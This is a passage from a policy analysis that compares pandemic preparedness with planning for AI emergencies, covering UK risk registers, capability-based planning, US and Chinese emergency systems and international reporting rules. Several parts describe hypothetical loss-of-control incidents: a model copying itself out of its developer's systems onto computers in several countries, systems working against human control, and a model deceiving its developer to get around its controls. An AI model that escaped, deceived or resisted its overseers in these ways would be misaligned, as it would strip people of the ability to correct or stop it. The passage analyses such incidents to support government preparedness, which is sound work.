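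A better risk assessment can correct a bad scenario, but it can't make a department finish the work that an exercise has shown to be necessary. To address this, the Inquiry recommended an independent statutory body to examine the country's preparedness. The UK Government (2025) admitted in its Resilience Action Plan that it had not been as prepared as it should have been, but it rejected the new body, arguing that ministers must remain responsible for their own plans. It offered expert panels instead, each with a chair from outside government. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a report on the plan's first year, records a pilot in December 2025, with the full programme still to come. A future government could drop these panels more easily than a body created by Parliament.

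The assessment's pandemic scenario now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are reviewing whether to use several scenarios for each risk, and any changes will begin in 2027. The Cabinet Office ran the UK's largest pandemic exercise, and the early findings informed a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.

### AI as a chronic risk

The government divides risks into acute ones, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, and chronic ones, which do gradual damage over many years, and only the acute ones appear on the grid. It classes pandemics as acute and AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance as chronic.

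The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published with the Resilience Action Plan in July 2025, includes AI among its 26 risks. It gives none of them a likelihood score because it considers assessments based on probability less effective for long-lasting problems that affect whole systems. It uses evidence reviews, workshops about possible futures, and maps of how one risk could worsen another. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, job losses and an arms race between countries, and warns that AI could help people carry out cyber attacks or design biological weapons. It notes that advances may outpace safety measures, but does not discuss people losing control of an AI system.

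Mengesha and colleagues argue that the UK's method excludes the AI risks that are hardest to anticipate. The government's recent publications fully support only one of their three reasons.

| Claim about the UK system | What the 2025 and 2026 publications show |
|---|---|
| AI is a chronic driver of other risks, rather than an acute risk | Correct |
| Assessors look only two years ahead | True of malicious acts; for accidents and natural hazards they look five years ahead |
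| Assessors exclude risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year | The guide to the register mentions no such limit; its lowest band is simply "below 0.2 per cent" |

Their sources for the horizon and the limit date from 2018 and 2021. An accidental loss of control would presumably count as non-malicious, so assessors would consider it over the next five years. If the limit still applies to the classified assessment, it would exclude very little. A chance of 1 in 100,000 a year is about 0.005 per cent over five years, a fortieth of the top of the lowest band. The limit would exclude a very large asteroid impact but not a supereruption. Mengesha and colleagues note that some forecasts already put severe AI risks well above the limit, so it cannot explain why those risks are not on the register.

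The chronic label is a better explanation, though it does not exclude AI altogether. Whenever officials update the register, the department responsible for an acute risk must show how chronic risks, including AI, affect it. For example, if AI made it easier to build a biological weapon, the department responsible for that kind of attack could raise its likelihood score. That department already has a plan for such an attack. Loss of control has no entry of its own on the public register, so it has no reasonable worst case, no score and no lead department. The government does withhold a few highly sensitive risks, so the classified assessment may contain more.

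Climate change offers a precedent for listing AI as both a chronic and an acute risk. The government treats climate change as chronic, but also scores the heatwaves and floods it worsens as acute risks. Officials could likewise keep the chapter on AI's gradual effects and add an acute scenario in which a company loses control of a model.

### Planning by capability

An acute scenario for AI would need a likelihood score, and experts disagree widely about what it should be. Mengesha and colleagues, who worked in a taskforce at the non-profit Arcadia Impact, suggest that governments imagine many different AI crises and ask which abilities would be useful across them, without first deciding which crisis is the most likely.

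This is capability-based planning, which developed in defence and later spread to homeland security. In the 2000s the US government derived a list of target capabilities from 15 imagined disasters, 12 of which involved terrorism. The list was therefore weighted towards capabilities that are useful after an attack. The choice of scenarios served as a forecast, and it reflected what people feared in the years after September 2001.

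To make that bias visible, Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios by a fixed rule. They begin with four classes of AI crisis: loss of control, biological attacks or accidents, cyber attacks, and concentration of power. For each class, they pick three yes-or-no questions. The questions for biology are whether anyone intends the harm, whether the user has permission to use the AI for that purpose, and whether only a few people have access to the technology. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each combination. A terrorist using a widely available model would fit one, and an accident at one of the few licensed laboratories with a powerful design tool another.

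When several scenarios fit, the paper uses the more severe one, which biases the collection towards disaster. Four classes with eight combinations each would give 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the actual total as both 28 and 29.

They describe each government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI system by cutting off its computing power. They then rate each capability in each scenario on five criteria. Three of these, which they call gates, have yes-or-no answers, and the other two use a scale from 1 to 3.

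The table below gives hypothetical ratings for the power to cut off computing in two scenarios. In both, an unreleased model copies itself out of its developer's systems. In the first, it is running on servers rented from one cloud company. In the second, copies have spread to thousands of private computers in several countries.

| Criterion | Question | One cloud company | Thousands of computers |
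|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Does the scenario create a need for this capability? | Yes | Yes |
| Effectiveness (1–3) | How much would it improve the outcome? | 3 | 1 |
| Necessary | Would the response fail without it? | Yes | No |
| Externalities (1–3) | How much harm would the measure itself do? | 2 | 3 |
| Deployable | Could a competent government improvise it in time? | No | No |

Timing affects every answer. The rater divides the scenario into stages and picks the earliest stage when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government would know about it and agree to act, and the measure could reach its target. In the first scenario, that might be an hour after the developer discovers the copy. For the last criterion, the rater moves forward through the stages until waiting longer would make the measure less effective or more harmful. If the model could leave the cloud company within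 a day, officials would have less than a day to find the right legal power and person to call. A government that hadn't arranged both in advance would probably be too late.

The government then chooses a rule for deciding which capabilities deserve priority. Mengesha and colleagues tested five.

| Rule | What a capability needs in order to pass | One cloud company | Thousands of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
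| No-regret | Applicable; effectiveness at least 2; externalities no more than 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Decisive-only | Effectiveness 3; externalities no more than 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Do-no-harm | Effectiveness at least 2; externalities 1 | Fail | Fail |
| Load-bearing | Necessary; effectiveness at least 2 | Pass | Fail |
| Worst-case | As for load-bearing, but only in scenarios that threaten human extinction or similar | Fail | Fail |

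The last row assumes that both scenarios would be global catastrophes but not existential ones. A capability's final score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which it passes. With only these two scenarios, cutting off computing would score 0.5 under the no-regret rule and zero under do-no-harm, because innocent customers of the cloud company would also lose service. A cautious government and a bold one can therefore use the same ratings and reach different priorities. None of the five rules uses the deployability rating, which shows which capabilities a government must build before a crisis.

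### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have so far rated 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They found that governments could improvise more of the response to biological and cyber crises than to loss of control or concentration of power. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could put together in time was 38 per cent for biological crises, 36 per cent for cyber crises, 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power.

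The direction of this result is plausible. Existing health agencies and cyber security centres could respond to a virus or computer attack that AI had helped to create, but no comparable service has experience of containing an AI system that its developer can no longer control. The percentages deserve little weight, because the research team made the ratings itself instead of asking outside experts, and it assumed a generally competent government without examining a real one. Covid-19 gives reason to doubt that assumption, since many people had considered the UK among the best-prepared countries in the world.

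In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". If that is right, adding capabilities gradually would bring little benefit until nearly all of them were in place. But a capability counts as indispensable only because a rater judged that nothing else could substitute for it, and nobody has yet tried to respond to such a crisis. Engineers might find a substitute that the raters had not considered.

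Two kinds of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before it has settled how much risk it will accept. Part of this agreement follows from how they defined the rules. Any capability that passes decisive-only or do-no-harm in a scenario also passes no-regret, and any that passes worst-case also passes load-bearing. When they counted only measures that would decide the outcome, the order changed sharply. Mobilising institutions passed in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing an AI system where people were using it passed in 32 per cent, the highest share of any capability.

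One complete set of ratings would need more than 9,000 judgements, because 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios make 1,820 combinations, each with five ratings. Mengesha and colleagues experimented with using language models as raters, but accept that someone would first have to check the models' answers against those of human experts.

They propose using the UK's National Capabilities Assessment for this work, and call it the only route currently available for preparing the country for an acute AI crisis. But according to the Cabinet Office, the 2026 assessment tested 23 response capabilities against the reasonable worst cases in the government's planning assumptions. If none of those cases involves a loss of control over AI, the assessment will test the government's readiness for one only indirectly, for instance through its plans for a cyber attack. To test it directly, the government would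 first have to add AI scenarios to its planning assumptions.

### Planning without probabilities

Before Covid-19, UK officials correctly ranked a pandemic as the top risk, but they prepared for only one version of it. Mengesha and colleagues cite Covid-19 as a reason to move away from ranking risks by likelihood. It is better evidence for using several scenarios than for abandoning probabilities.

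Their way of choosing scenarios could have helped with that. If planners in 2015 had asked whether a new disease would spread quickly between people, whether people without symptoms could pass it on, and whether an effective drug already existed, the combinations of answers would have given them eight pandemics to plan for instead of one. Mass testing would have been useful in several of them, including some that resembled Covid-19, so its absence from the plans would have been easier to notice. Planners could still have given a pandemic a likelihood score.

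The most serious objection to planning by capability is that it gives a government no basis for deciding how much to spend. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their ratings rank capabilities but can't be used to divide a budget between them. A minister deciding between a vaccine factory and a team of AI specialists needs to know what each would cost, how much harm it would prevent, and how likely that harm is. The UK can partly justify its plan to spend £4.2 billion on flood defences over three years with the Environment Agency's estimate that 6.3 million properties in England are at risk, but no comparable estimate exists for a loss of control over AI.

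Counting every scenario equally has the same effect as treating them all as equally likely, so leaving out probabilities does not make the method neutral either. A measure that helps in eight of the 28 scenarios will rank above one that helps in four, even if those four are each five times as likely. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scenarios becomes a hidden set of weights, but adding explicit weights would bring back the forecasts they want to avoid.

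When experts' estimates of a risk's likelihood differ by a factor of a hundred or more, officials would still have to pick one of five bands, and their choice could hide the disagreement from the minister who relied on it. They could report a range and also work backwards from the cost of a measure. A measure that costs £10 million and could avert £10 billion of damage is worth buying if its chance of doing so is above one in a thousand. Experts who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree that it is higher than that.

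This calculation favours cheap measures, such as those Mengesha and colleagues recommend first. They want governments to name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and to check which contacts they already have at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. Governments can do both without a precise forecast. A legal power to cut off cloud computing would also be cheap to create, but a government that used it by mistake could shut down hospitals and banks, so the power's likely benefits would need closer study.

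## Pandemic emergency planning as a model for AI emergencies

In December 2022, six days after the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law, the US Congress created an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy within the White House as the lead institution for pandemics. AI policy researchers soon proposed something similar for AI. By the middle of 2025, the pandemic office still existed on paper but had no staff.

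### The White House pandemic office

The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* makes the office's director the President's principal adviser on pandemics and other biological threats, with a seat on the National Security Council. The director coordinates the federal departments and helps settle which is responsible for what. The director also oversees drills and the reports agencies write after a drill or a real outbreak, and must see that agencies act on the findings "to the maximum extent feasible". That duty addresses the kind of failure to act on findings that followed Britain's Exercise Cygnus.

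The director must appoint an industry liaison within ten days of the start of a federal response. By the twentieth day, the liaison must identify the affected industries and plan how to stay in touch with them. The director must also report to Congress every two years on biological threats and gaps in the government's preparations.

The office has little power of its own. It cannot order a quarantine, and other agencies may give the director information but do not have to. It can employ at most 25 people, though other agencies can lend it more. Its influence depends mostly on whether the President listens to it.

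The Biden White House appointed Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general, as director, with Nikki Romanik as his deputy. Romanik later wrote in Think Global Health that the team grew to more than 20 experts and led the domestic responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* puts the peak at 15 employees in 2024. Borrowed staff may explain the difference.

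The Trump administration inherited six of these people in January 2025, and all had left by the end of June. NOTUS describes Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert who resigned that July, as the office's head, but Romanik says he instead ran a separate biosecurity team at the National Security Council. The office then stood empty for about a year. In early July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration borrowed Sara Brenner from the health department to run it, with no other staff.

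KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as director on 18 November. Twelve days later the health secretary announced that she would become acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to The Straits Times' *Sara Brenner to take over as acting US FDA commissioner* (2026). Neither that report nor CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally* named anyone to replace her at the pandemic office.

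A White House spokesperson told NOTUS that three White House councils were handling pandemic preparedness together, so some of the work may have continued elsewhere. Most of the criticism comes from former officials, who have a stake in how people judge their work. The missed deadlines are harder to dismiss. In 2025 President Trump ordered new rules, all due within 180 days, for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. They had not appeared by July 2026, and one former official blamed constant turnover among the staff responsible.

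### The proposal to copy the office for AI

Akash Wasil's 2024 article in the Georgetown Security Studies Review begins with a gap in President Biden's executive order on AI. The order directed agencies to test models for dangerous abilities but did not specify what the government should do if tests found them. If the Department of Energy found that a new system could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, officials would have to work out a response in a hurry.

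Wasil would fill the gap by copying five of the pandemic office's functions:

| Function | What it would mean for AI |
|---|---|
| Broad threat assessment | Looking for dangers that no existing agency covers, such as loss of control |
| Coordination | Settling in advance which agency does what |
| International cooperation | Getting other countries to adopt safeguards and report dangers |
| Drills | Rehearsing emergencies that leave little time to act |
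| Access to the President | Getting a warning to the top quickly |

He suggests two scenarios for drills. In one, a whistleblower reveals that people can use a model already on the market to design a new biological weapon, and the government has little time to act before the method spreads. In the other, an AI system begins to automate AI research and soon produces systems that existing safeguards cannot control. Wasil and several co-authors developed the idea in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), which also draws on counter-terrorism and cybersecurity.

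Wasil concedes that AI differs from biology, chiefly in that scientists understand it less well and its dangers are more varied. These differences affect some of these functions more than others. An official can brief the President or settle a dispute between two departments without knowing why a model behaves as it does, but threat assessment depends on that knowledge, so it is affected most. Because AI's dangers are more varied, an AI office would also need to work with more agencies than a pandemic office does, including some that rarely deal with emergencies.

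Drills would be harder to copy than Wasil suggests. He writes that the pandemic office is instructed to conduct them, but under the statute the director only oversees exercises that agencies hold under other laws. An AI director with the same clause would have little to oversee unless Congress also required the exercises. Researchers have begun to run their own. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the National Security Council's senior committee and recommended a US response. Such exercises can expose a missing power or a confused chain of command, but RAND cannot make an agency fix these problems.

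The industry liaison, which Wasil does not discuss, may be the most useful part of the law to copy. Government laboratories and hospitals produce much of the information that officials need in a pandemic, but in an AI emergency most of it would be inside one company. An AI office would need a permanent liaison because ten days would be far too long to wait for one.

Wasil wrote before the pandemic office lost its staff. Placing an office close to the President gives it access, but also lets the President neglect it without asking Congress. An AI office inside an established department would have less access to the President but be harder to empty, because it would share the department's career staff and budget.

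### One incident from detection to recovery

Suppose an American company finds that one of its models is running outside its control on other firms' computers in three countries, and that its engineers cannot stop it alone. The table compares the main US arrangements for a pandemic with those that would apply to this incident.

| Stage | Pandemic | The AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Doctors and laboratories report listed diseases to health departments | The developer reports some incidents to state authorities |
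| Declaration | The health secretary can declare a public health emergency | No dedicated procedure; the President has general emergency powers |
| Containment | Federal and state officials can isolate and quarantine people | Action by the firms involved, court warrants, requests to other governments |
| Recovery | Disaster aid, and a White House director who must follow up the lessons | Disaster aid if the incident qualifies; no official with that duty |

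The easiest measures come before an incident is detected. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), urges governments to help protect both the files that hold a trained model and the techniques behind it. It also calls on governments and developers to build a stronger safety culture. These steps resemble rules for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, and they would do little once the model was running elsewhere.

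Disease surveillance works partly because the people who report a disease did not cause it. A doctor who sees an unusual pneumonia has little reason to hide it, whereas an AI developer that reports an escaped model may invite lawsuits and lose customers. The developer may also not realise that its model caused the incident. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to establish that its agents had probably broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. Cloud companies and the victims of an attack are closer to the doctor's position, but the US reporting laws place the duty to report on developers.

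Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines in Europe and the United States.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
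| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |

The company in the example might be able to wait longer than any of these. California allows up to 15 days when nobody is in imminent danger. Its law requires developers to report a loss of control if it has caused death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. A model that had simply ended up on other firms' computers without hurting anyone might meet neither test. Doctors, by contrast, often have to report a suspected case of a listed disease before a laboratory confirms it.

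Once officials knew about the incident, someone would have to declare it an emergency. In a disease outbreak, the health secretary can do this for 90 days at a time, which releases money and relaxes some rules for hospitals. A related declaration lets the Food and Drug Administration authorise tests and vaccines before full approval. These powers are useful because Congress decided beforehand what each declaration would allow.

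Loss of control has begun to appear in legislation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cites SB 53 and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senator Josh Hawley and a colleague introduced. But a law that names a danger may not give anyone the power to respond to it. In a loss-of-control incident, the President could declare a national emergency under general legislation and look for a suitable power. One candidate is the power to close or take over wire communications during a war or threat of war. Congress wrote it for telephones and telegraphs, and government lawyers would have to decide within hours whether a runaway AI model amounted to a threat of war.

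Officials would also need to agree on what they were declaring. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, limits loss of control to cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, but acknowledges that other response plans define it more broadly. On the first day of the company's incident, nobody would know how hard the model was to stop, so officials couldn't tell whether the incident met the narrow definition. Because that definition depends on the final cost of regaining control, it is better suited to studying catastrophes than to deciding whether to declare an emergency.

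For containment, Gruetzemacher distinguishes between accidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, and systems that actively work against human control. He sorts containment measures into three classes by severity.

| Class | System working against human control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic shut-offs and compulsory human approval |
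| 1 | Shutting down networks and denying computing power, together with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, and separation of national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down electricity and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

The measures for accidents resemble the automatic halts that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. Regulators can set them up in advance, and restarting is quick. If a system resists, Gruetzemacher wants officials to escalate step by step, with explicit authorisation. He would keep the restrictions in place until the threat is gone, because lifting them sooner would restore the earlier conditions. Governments faced the same problem in 2020, when lockdowns ended before a vaccine was available and infections rose again.

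The incident in the example would probably start in Class 0 and could move to Class 1. The company could shut down its own services, and the other firms could suspend the accounts involved. The FBI has used court warrants to disable networks of hijacked computers, so it would have some precedent within the United States. American officials would depend on their counterparts in the other two countries. Cybersecurity agencies are therefore a closer model for this stage than health agencies. Gruetzemacher's stages also closely follow the standard US guidance on computer security incidents.

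Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should work even when both are poor. That is hard to accept for the stronger measures, such as cutting the electricity. Passengers lose two weeks if health officers quarantine their ship by mistake, but a mistaken power cut may kill patients on life support and cause the food supply to fail, as he warns. No responsible official would order one without good evidence that the threat was real, so verification has to be part of the plan.

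Recovery would look much like recovery from a storm, so the annex on basic needs that FEMA lacks would cover much of it. Gruetzemacher argues that reserves of food, medicines and electricity would also make a shutdown less harmful, so leaders would be more willing to order one when necessary. He calls such investment politically easier than slowing AI development. It probably is, but governments let pandemic stockpiles run down.

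The pandemic system's remaining advantage at this stage is that the pandemic office's director must ensure that agencies carry out the recommendations in their after-action reports. After the AI incident, the developer, the cloud firms and the FBI might each write a report, but no official would be responsible for combining them.

### China's emergency system

China has gone further in including AI in its general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues trace that system to the early 2000s. Its national Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. The authorities have used these phases for natural disasters, serious accidents and disease outbreaks.

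In February 2025, China's new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told a Politburo meeting that China should establish early warning and emergency response for AI. In September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that provide generative AI. The guidelines divide security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describe what a provider should do in each of four phases.

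This addresses one of Wasil's complaints, because AI now has a place in the national plan before any disaster. The content is less impressive, since the guidelines are a recommended practice for companies, and Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The compulsory assessment before release requires providers to show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", so it could block a politically embarrassing chatbot without detecting a dangerous one.

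Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities to test for and what safeguards each would trigger. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. Their proposal strengthens the first two phases of the Chinese system, which are already its most developed, and leaves response and recovery largely unchanged.

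Covid-19 also showed that a reporting system can fail when local officials withhold information. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, China built a network for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to the national authorities. In Wuhan in December 2019, local officials held back reports that should have gone through it. A reporting system for AI could fail in the same way if a provincial government wanted to protect a local company.

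### International alarms for disease and AI

Nearly every country is bound by the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs how states report outbreaks. A government that learns of a worrying event asks four questions: whether the health effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment, even if it does not yet know the cause.

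WHO's director-general then decides, on the advice of an expert committee, whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration lets the director-general recommend measures, but the recommendations are not binding on governments. The director-general declared an emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, and many governments did little for another month. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency".

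In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), Isaak Mengesha, who also led the work on capability-based planning, takes the duty to notify as a model for AI. He argues that its main value is that it gives everyone the same information while the facts are still unclear. He cites experiments in which players had to pool money to stay below a dangerous climate threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Governments that have not agreed on what counts as an AI emergency may likewise hold back from cooperating.

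No treaty obliges one government to tell another about an AI incident. The nearest thing is a channel between the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US government announced the channel and a regular dialogue on advanced AI on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The two governments used different names for the dialogue, which China's statement called simply a dialogue on AI.

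A communication channel between the United States and China would cover much more of the risk from AI than from disease, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest models, whereas an outbreak can start anywhere. But the channel would only let the two governments warn each other. To match the International Health Regulations, they would also need to agree on which events they must report to each other, how quickly they must do so, and how to include the countries where the damage occurs.

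They would also have to deal with the harm a country can suffer for giving a warning. In November 2021 South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19, and other countries responded by banning travel from southern Africa. A government that reported an AI incident could expose its own company to foreign bans and reveal how advanced its technology was. The EU code reduces a similar problem for companies by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but that assurance would be less effective between rival states.

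Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans. A public authority would publish hypothetical emergencies, and developers, cloud companies and agencies would each file what they would do in them and what would prompt them to act. The authority could then spot, for instance, that two companies were each waiting for the other to act first. Firms might file vague plans to keep their options open, so he suggests financial penalties for those that fail to act as they promised. Penalties would make the registry harder to pass into law, but without them participants could file promises they don't intend to keep.

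The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted in May 2025, covers countries' obligations to each other once an outbreak is known. Under its central bargain, countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive some of the vaccines and drugs that companies make from them. The members left the details to an annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished.

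Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported that member states missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing (PABS) in May 2026 and gave themselves up to another year. According to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, richer countries want users to have anonymous access to the genetic sequences, while poorer countries object that nobody could then hold companies to their benefit-sharing obligations. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September negotiators were still discussing which laboratories and databases should take part, and even how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential. The target was still May 2027 after another round in November, according to WHO's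 *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

An AI agreement would face a similar dispute. Countries that host no leading developer could suffer from an incident and supply evidence about it, such as records from hospitals or power companies. They would want something in return, perhaps access to the defensive tools developers built from that evidence. Negotiators on AI have barely begun to discuss such a bargain, and the pandemic talks suggest that reaching one could take years.

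### Covid-19 as a test of how societies treat warnings

Early in the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, drew a pessimistic lesson from it for a future in which AI transforms the economy gradually (*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, 2020). Under the definition she used, world output would double over four years before it first doubled within a single year. Many people find this less frightening than a sudden leap because society would have time to learn from earlier AI systems, notice warning signs and agree that there was a problem.

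Krakovna argued that Covid-19 offered the same three advantages and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to buy protective equipment or expand testing. People were still dismissing the disease as "just like the flu" in March 2020. Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before there was agreement and risk looking hysterical. She expected the same with AI, where the danger is less tangible, and concluded that a gradual transition might not be much safer than a sudden one.

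Her argument is strongest on the last point. Many governments failed to stock masks for hospitals, even though mask supplies are easy to check. They have much less information when deciding whether to prepare for an AI system that does not yet exist.

The variation between countries is the strongest evidence against Krakovna's general conclusion. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, in 2015, South Korea changed its rules so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. By late February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day. In a later review of her article, Krakovna also wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. She took this as a sign that smaller AI disasters might teach institutions to respond better, at least to warnings like those they had already seen.

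The timescales also differ. A government that ignored Covid-19 for a month lost most of its chance to contain it, but a month matters less in an AI transition that lasts many years. Legislators have also acted on AI sooner than Krakovna's analogy would predict. California, New York, Europe and China all adopted reporting rules before any AI incident had killed people on the scale of a pandemic. But most of these rules concern warnings, and governments often failed on Covid-19 after they had received the warning. Krakovna's lesson therefore applies more to whether governments will act on warnings about a dangerous system than to whether they will receive them.

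### Institutions that exist before the crisis

Researchers at Chatham House, a policy institute in London, studied three crises for lessons on AI policy. They concluded that a crisis rarely creates ways of governing from nothing and mostly speeds up the use of existing ones. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had expert staff and emergency powers, every major economy was suffering, and people understood how bank failures spread. New banking rules followed, and many are still in force.

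In May 2017, WannaCry, malicious software that locked users out of their files, infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre coordinated the response through informal contacts, and the UK later strengthened its arrangements for cyber emergencies. Little changed internationally, because no international body was responsible. During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries improvised separately, argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

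Chatham House therefore recommends that governments draft agreements now so that they can adopt them quickly after an AI crisis, define emergency powers with clear triggers and judicial limits, and set up direct lines between leaders. It also recommends giving AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in emergencies, with teams of experts ready to help allied countries.

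WHO had existed for more than 70 years when Covid-19 appeared, with a treaty, an emergency committee and staff in most of the world. If existing institutions make a crisis response work, the response to Covid-19 should have gone better than the response to WannaCry. Chatham House replies that WHO could not enforce its rules and had already been weakened. That is true, but it changes the claim from "institutions must exist" to "institutions must be strong", and it is easy to call an institution weak after it has failed. The banking regulators of 2007 would also look weak if judged only by their failure to prevent the crash.

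The three cases also provide evidence about different things. Chatham House mainly examines whether a crisis led to lasting rules, which is separate from whether anyone stopped the harm. An independent researcher ended the spread of WannaCry by buying a domain name, while some hospital trusts had shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. The emergency response to WannaCry depended as much on luck and individual skill as on institutions.

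Chatham House suggests that governments settle the outline of a treaty in calm times and leave hard questions, such as who bears the costs, for later. The Pandemic Agreement casts doubt on this advice. WHO's members did roughly this when they put vaccine sharing into an annex, and countries still cannot sign the agreement. Chatham House's successful example, a 2016 amendment to cut the use of a group of climate-warming gases, had a complete draft years before countries agreed to it.

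The argument would be more useful if an institution were judged before the crisis by whether it has the legal power to act, money to spend, enough staff, and a record of fixing the faults found in its exercises, all of which outsiders can check. The White House pandemic office had a statute and a permanent place on the National Security Council, but in the summer of 2026 it had one employee, who was on loan.

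## Biosafety levels and the safety tiers of AI companies

In biology, much disaster prevention happens in laboratories, where four biosafety levels determine how strictly staff must contain the microbes they work with. In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, loosely based its AI Safety Levels on this system. It has since abandoned fixed tiers for future models, and US policy on dangerous pathogen research has also moved away from fixed categories.

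### The four laboratory levels

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) describe the levels in a joint manual.

| Level | Typical agents | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, lab coats, work on an open bench |
| 2 | Agents of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or a fine spray |
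| 3 | Agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as tuberculosis bacteria | Two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards, cabinets for all open work |
| 4 | Often fatal agents with no vaccine or treatment, such as Nipah virus | An isolated zone with filtered air; sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

The biosafety level depends on both the microbe and the procedure. Technicians can test a nasal swab for Covid-19 at level 2, but growing the virus calls for level 3, because an accident could put far more of it into the air. A separate scale sorts microbes into four risk groups by how ill they make people and whether a treatment exists. To choose a level, the scientist in charge starts from the risk group and adjusts for the experiment.

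The manual is only advice, but other rules give it force. An institution that receives NIH money for work with engineered genetic material must have a biosafety committee to review that work. Any laboratory that holds one of several dozen "select agents", such as anthrax or Ebola virus, must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, which inspect it and can stop the work. In 2019 the CDC halted select agent research at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, partly because of faults in how it decontaminated waste water. Government laboratories also need approval before they start. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, the Department of Agriculture's new animal disease facility still has to finish its technical checks before it can apply to use select agents at level 3.

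A private laboratory that takes no federal money and declares no select agents may never see a federal inspector. In Reedley, California, a city code officer noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse and discovered an unlicensed laboratory, where some vials were labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

### How Anthropic adapted the levels

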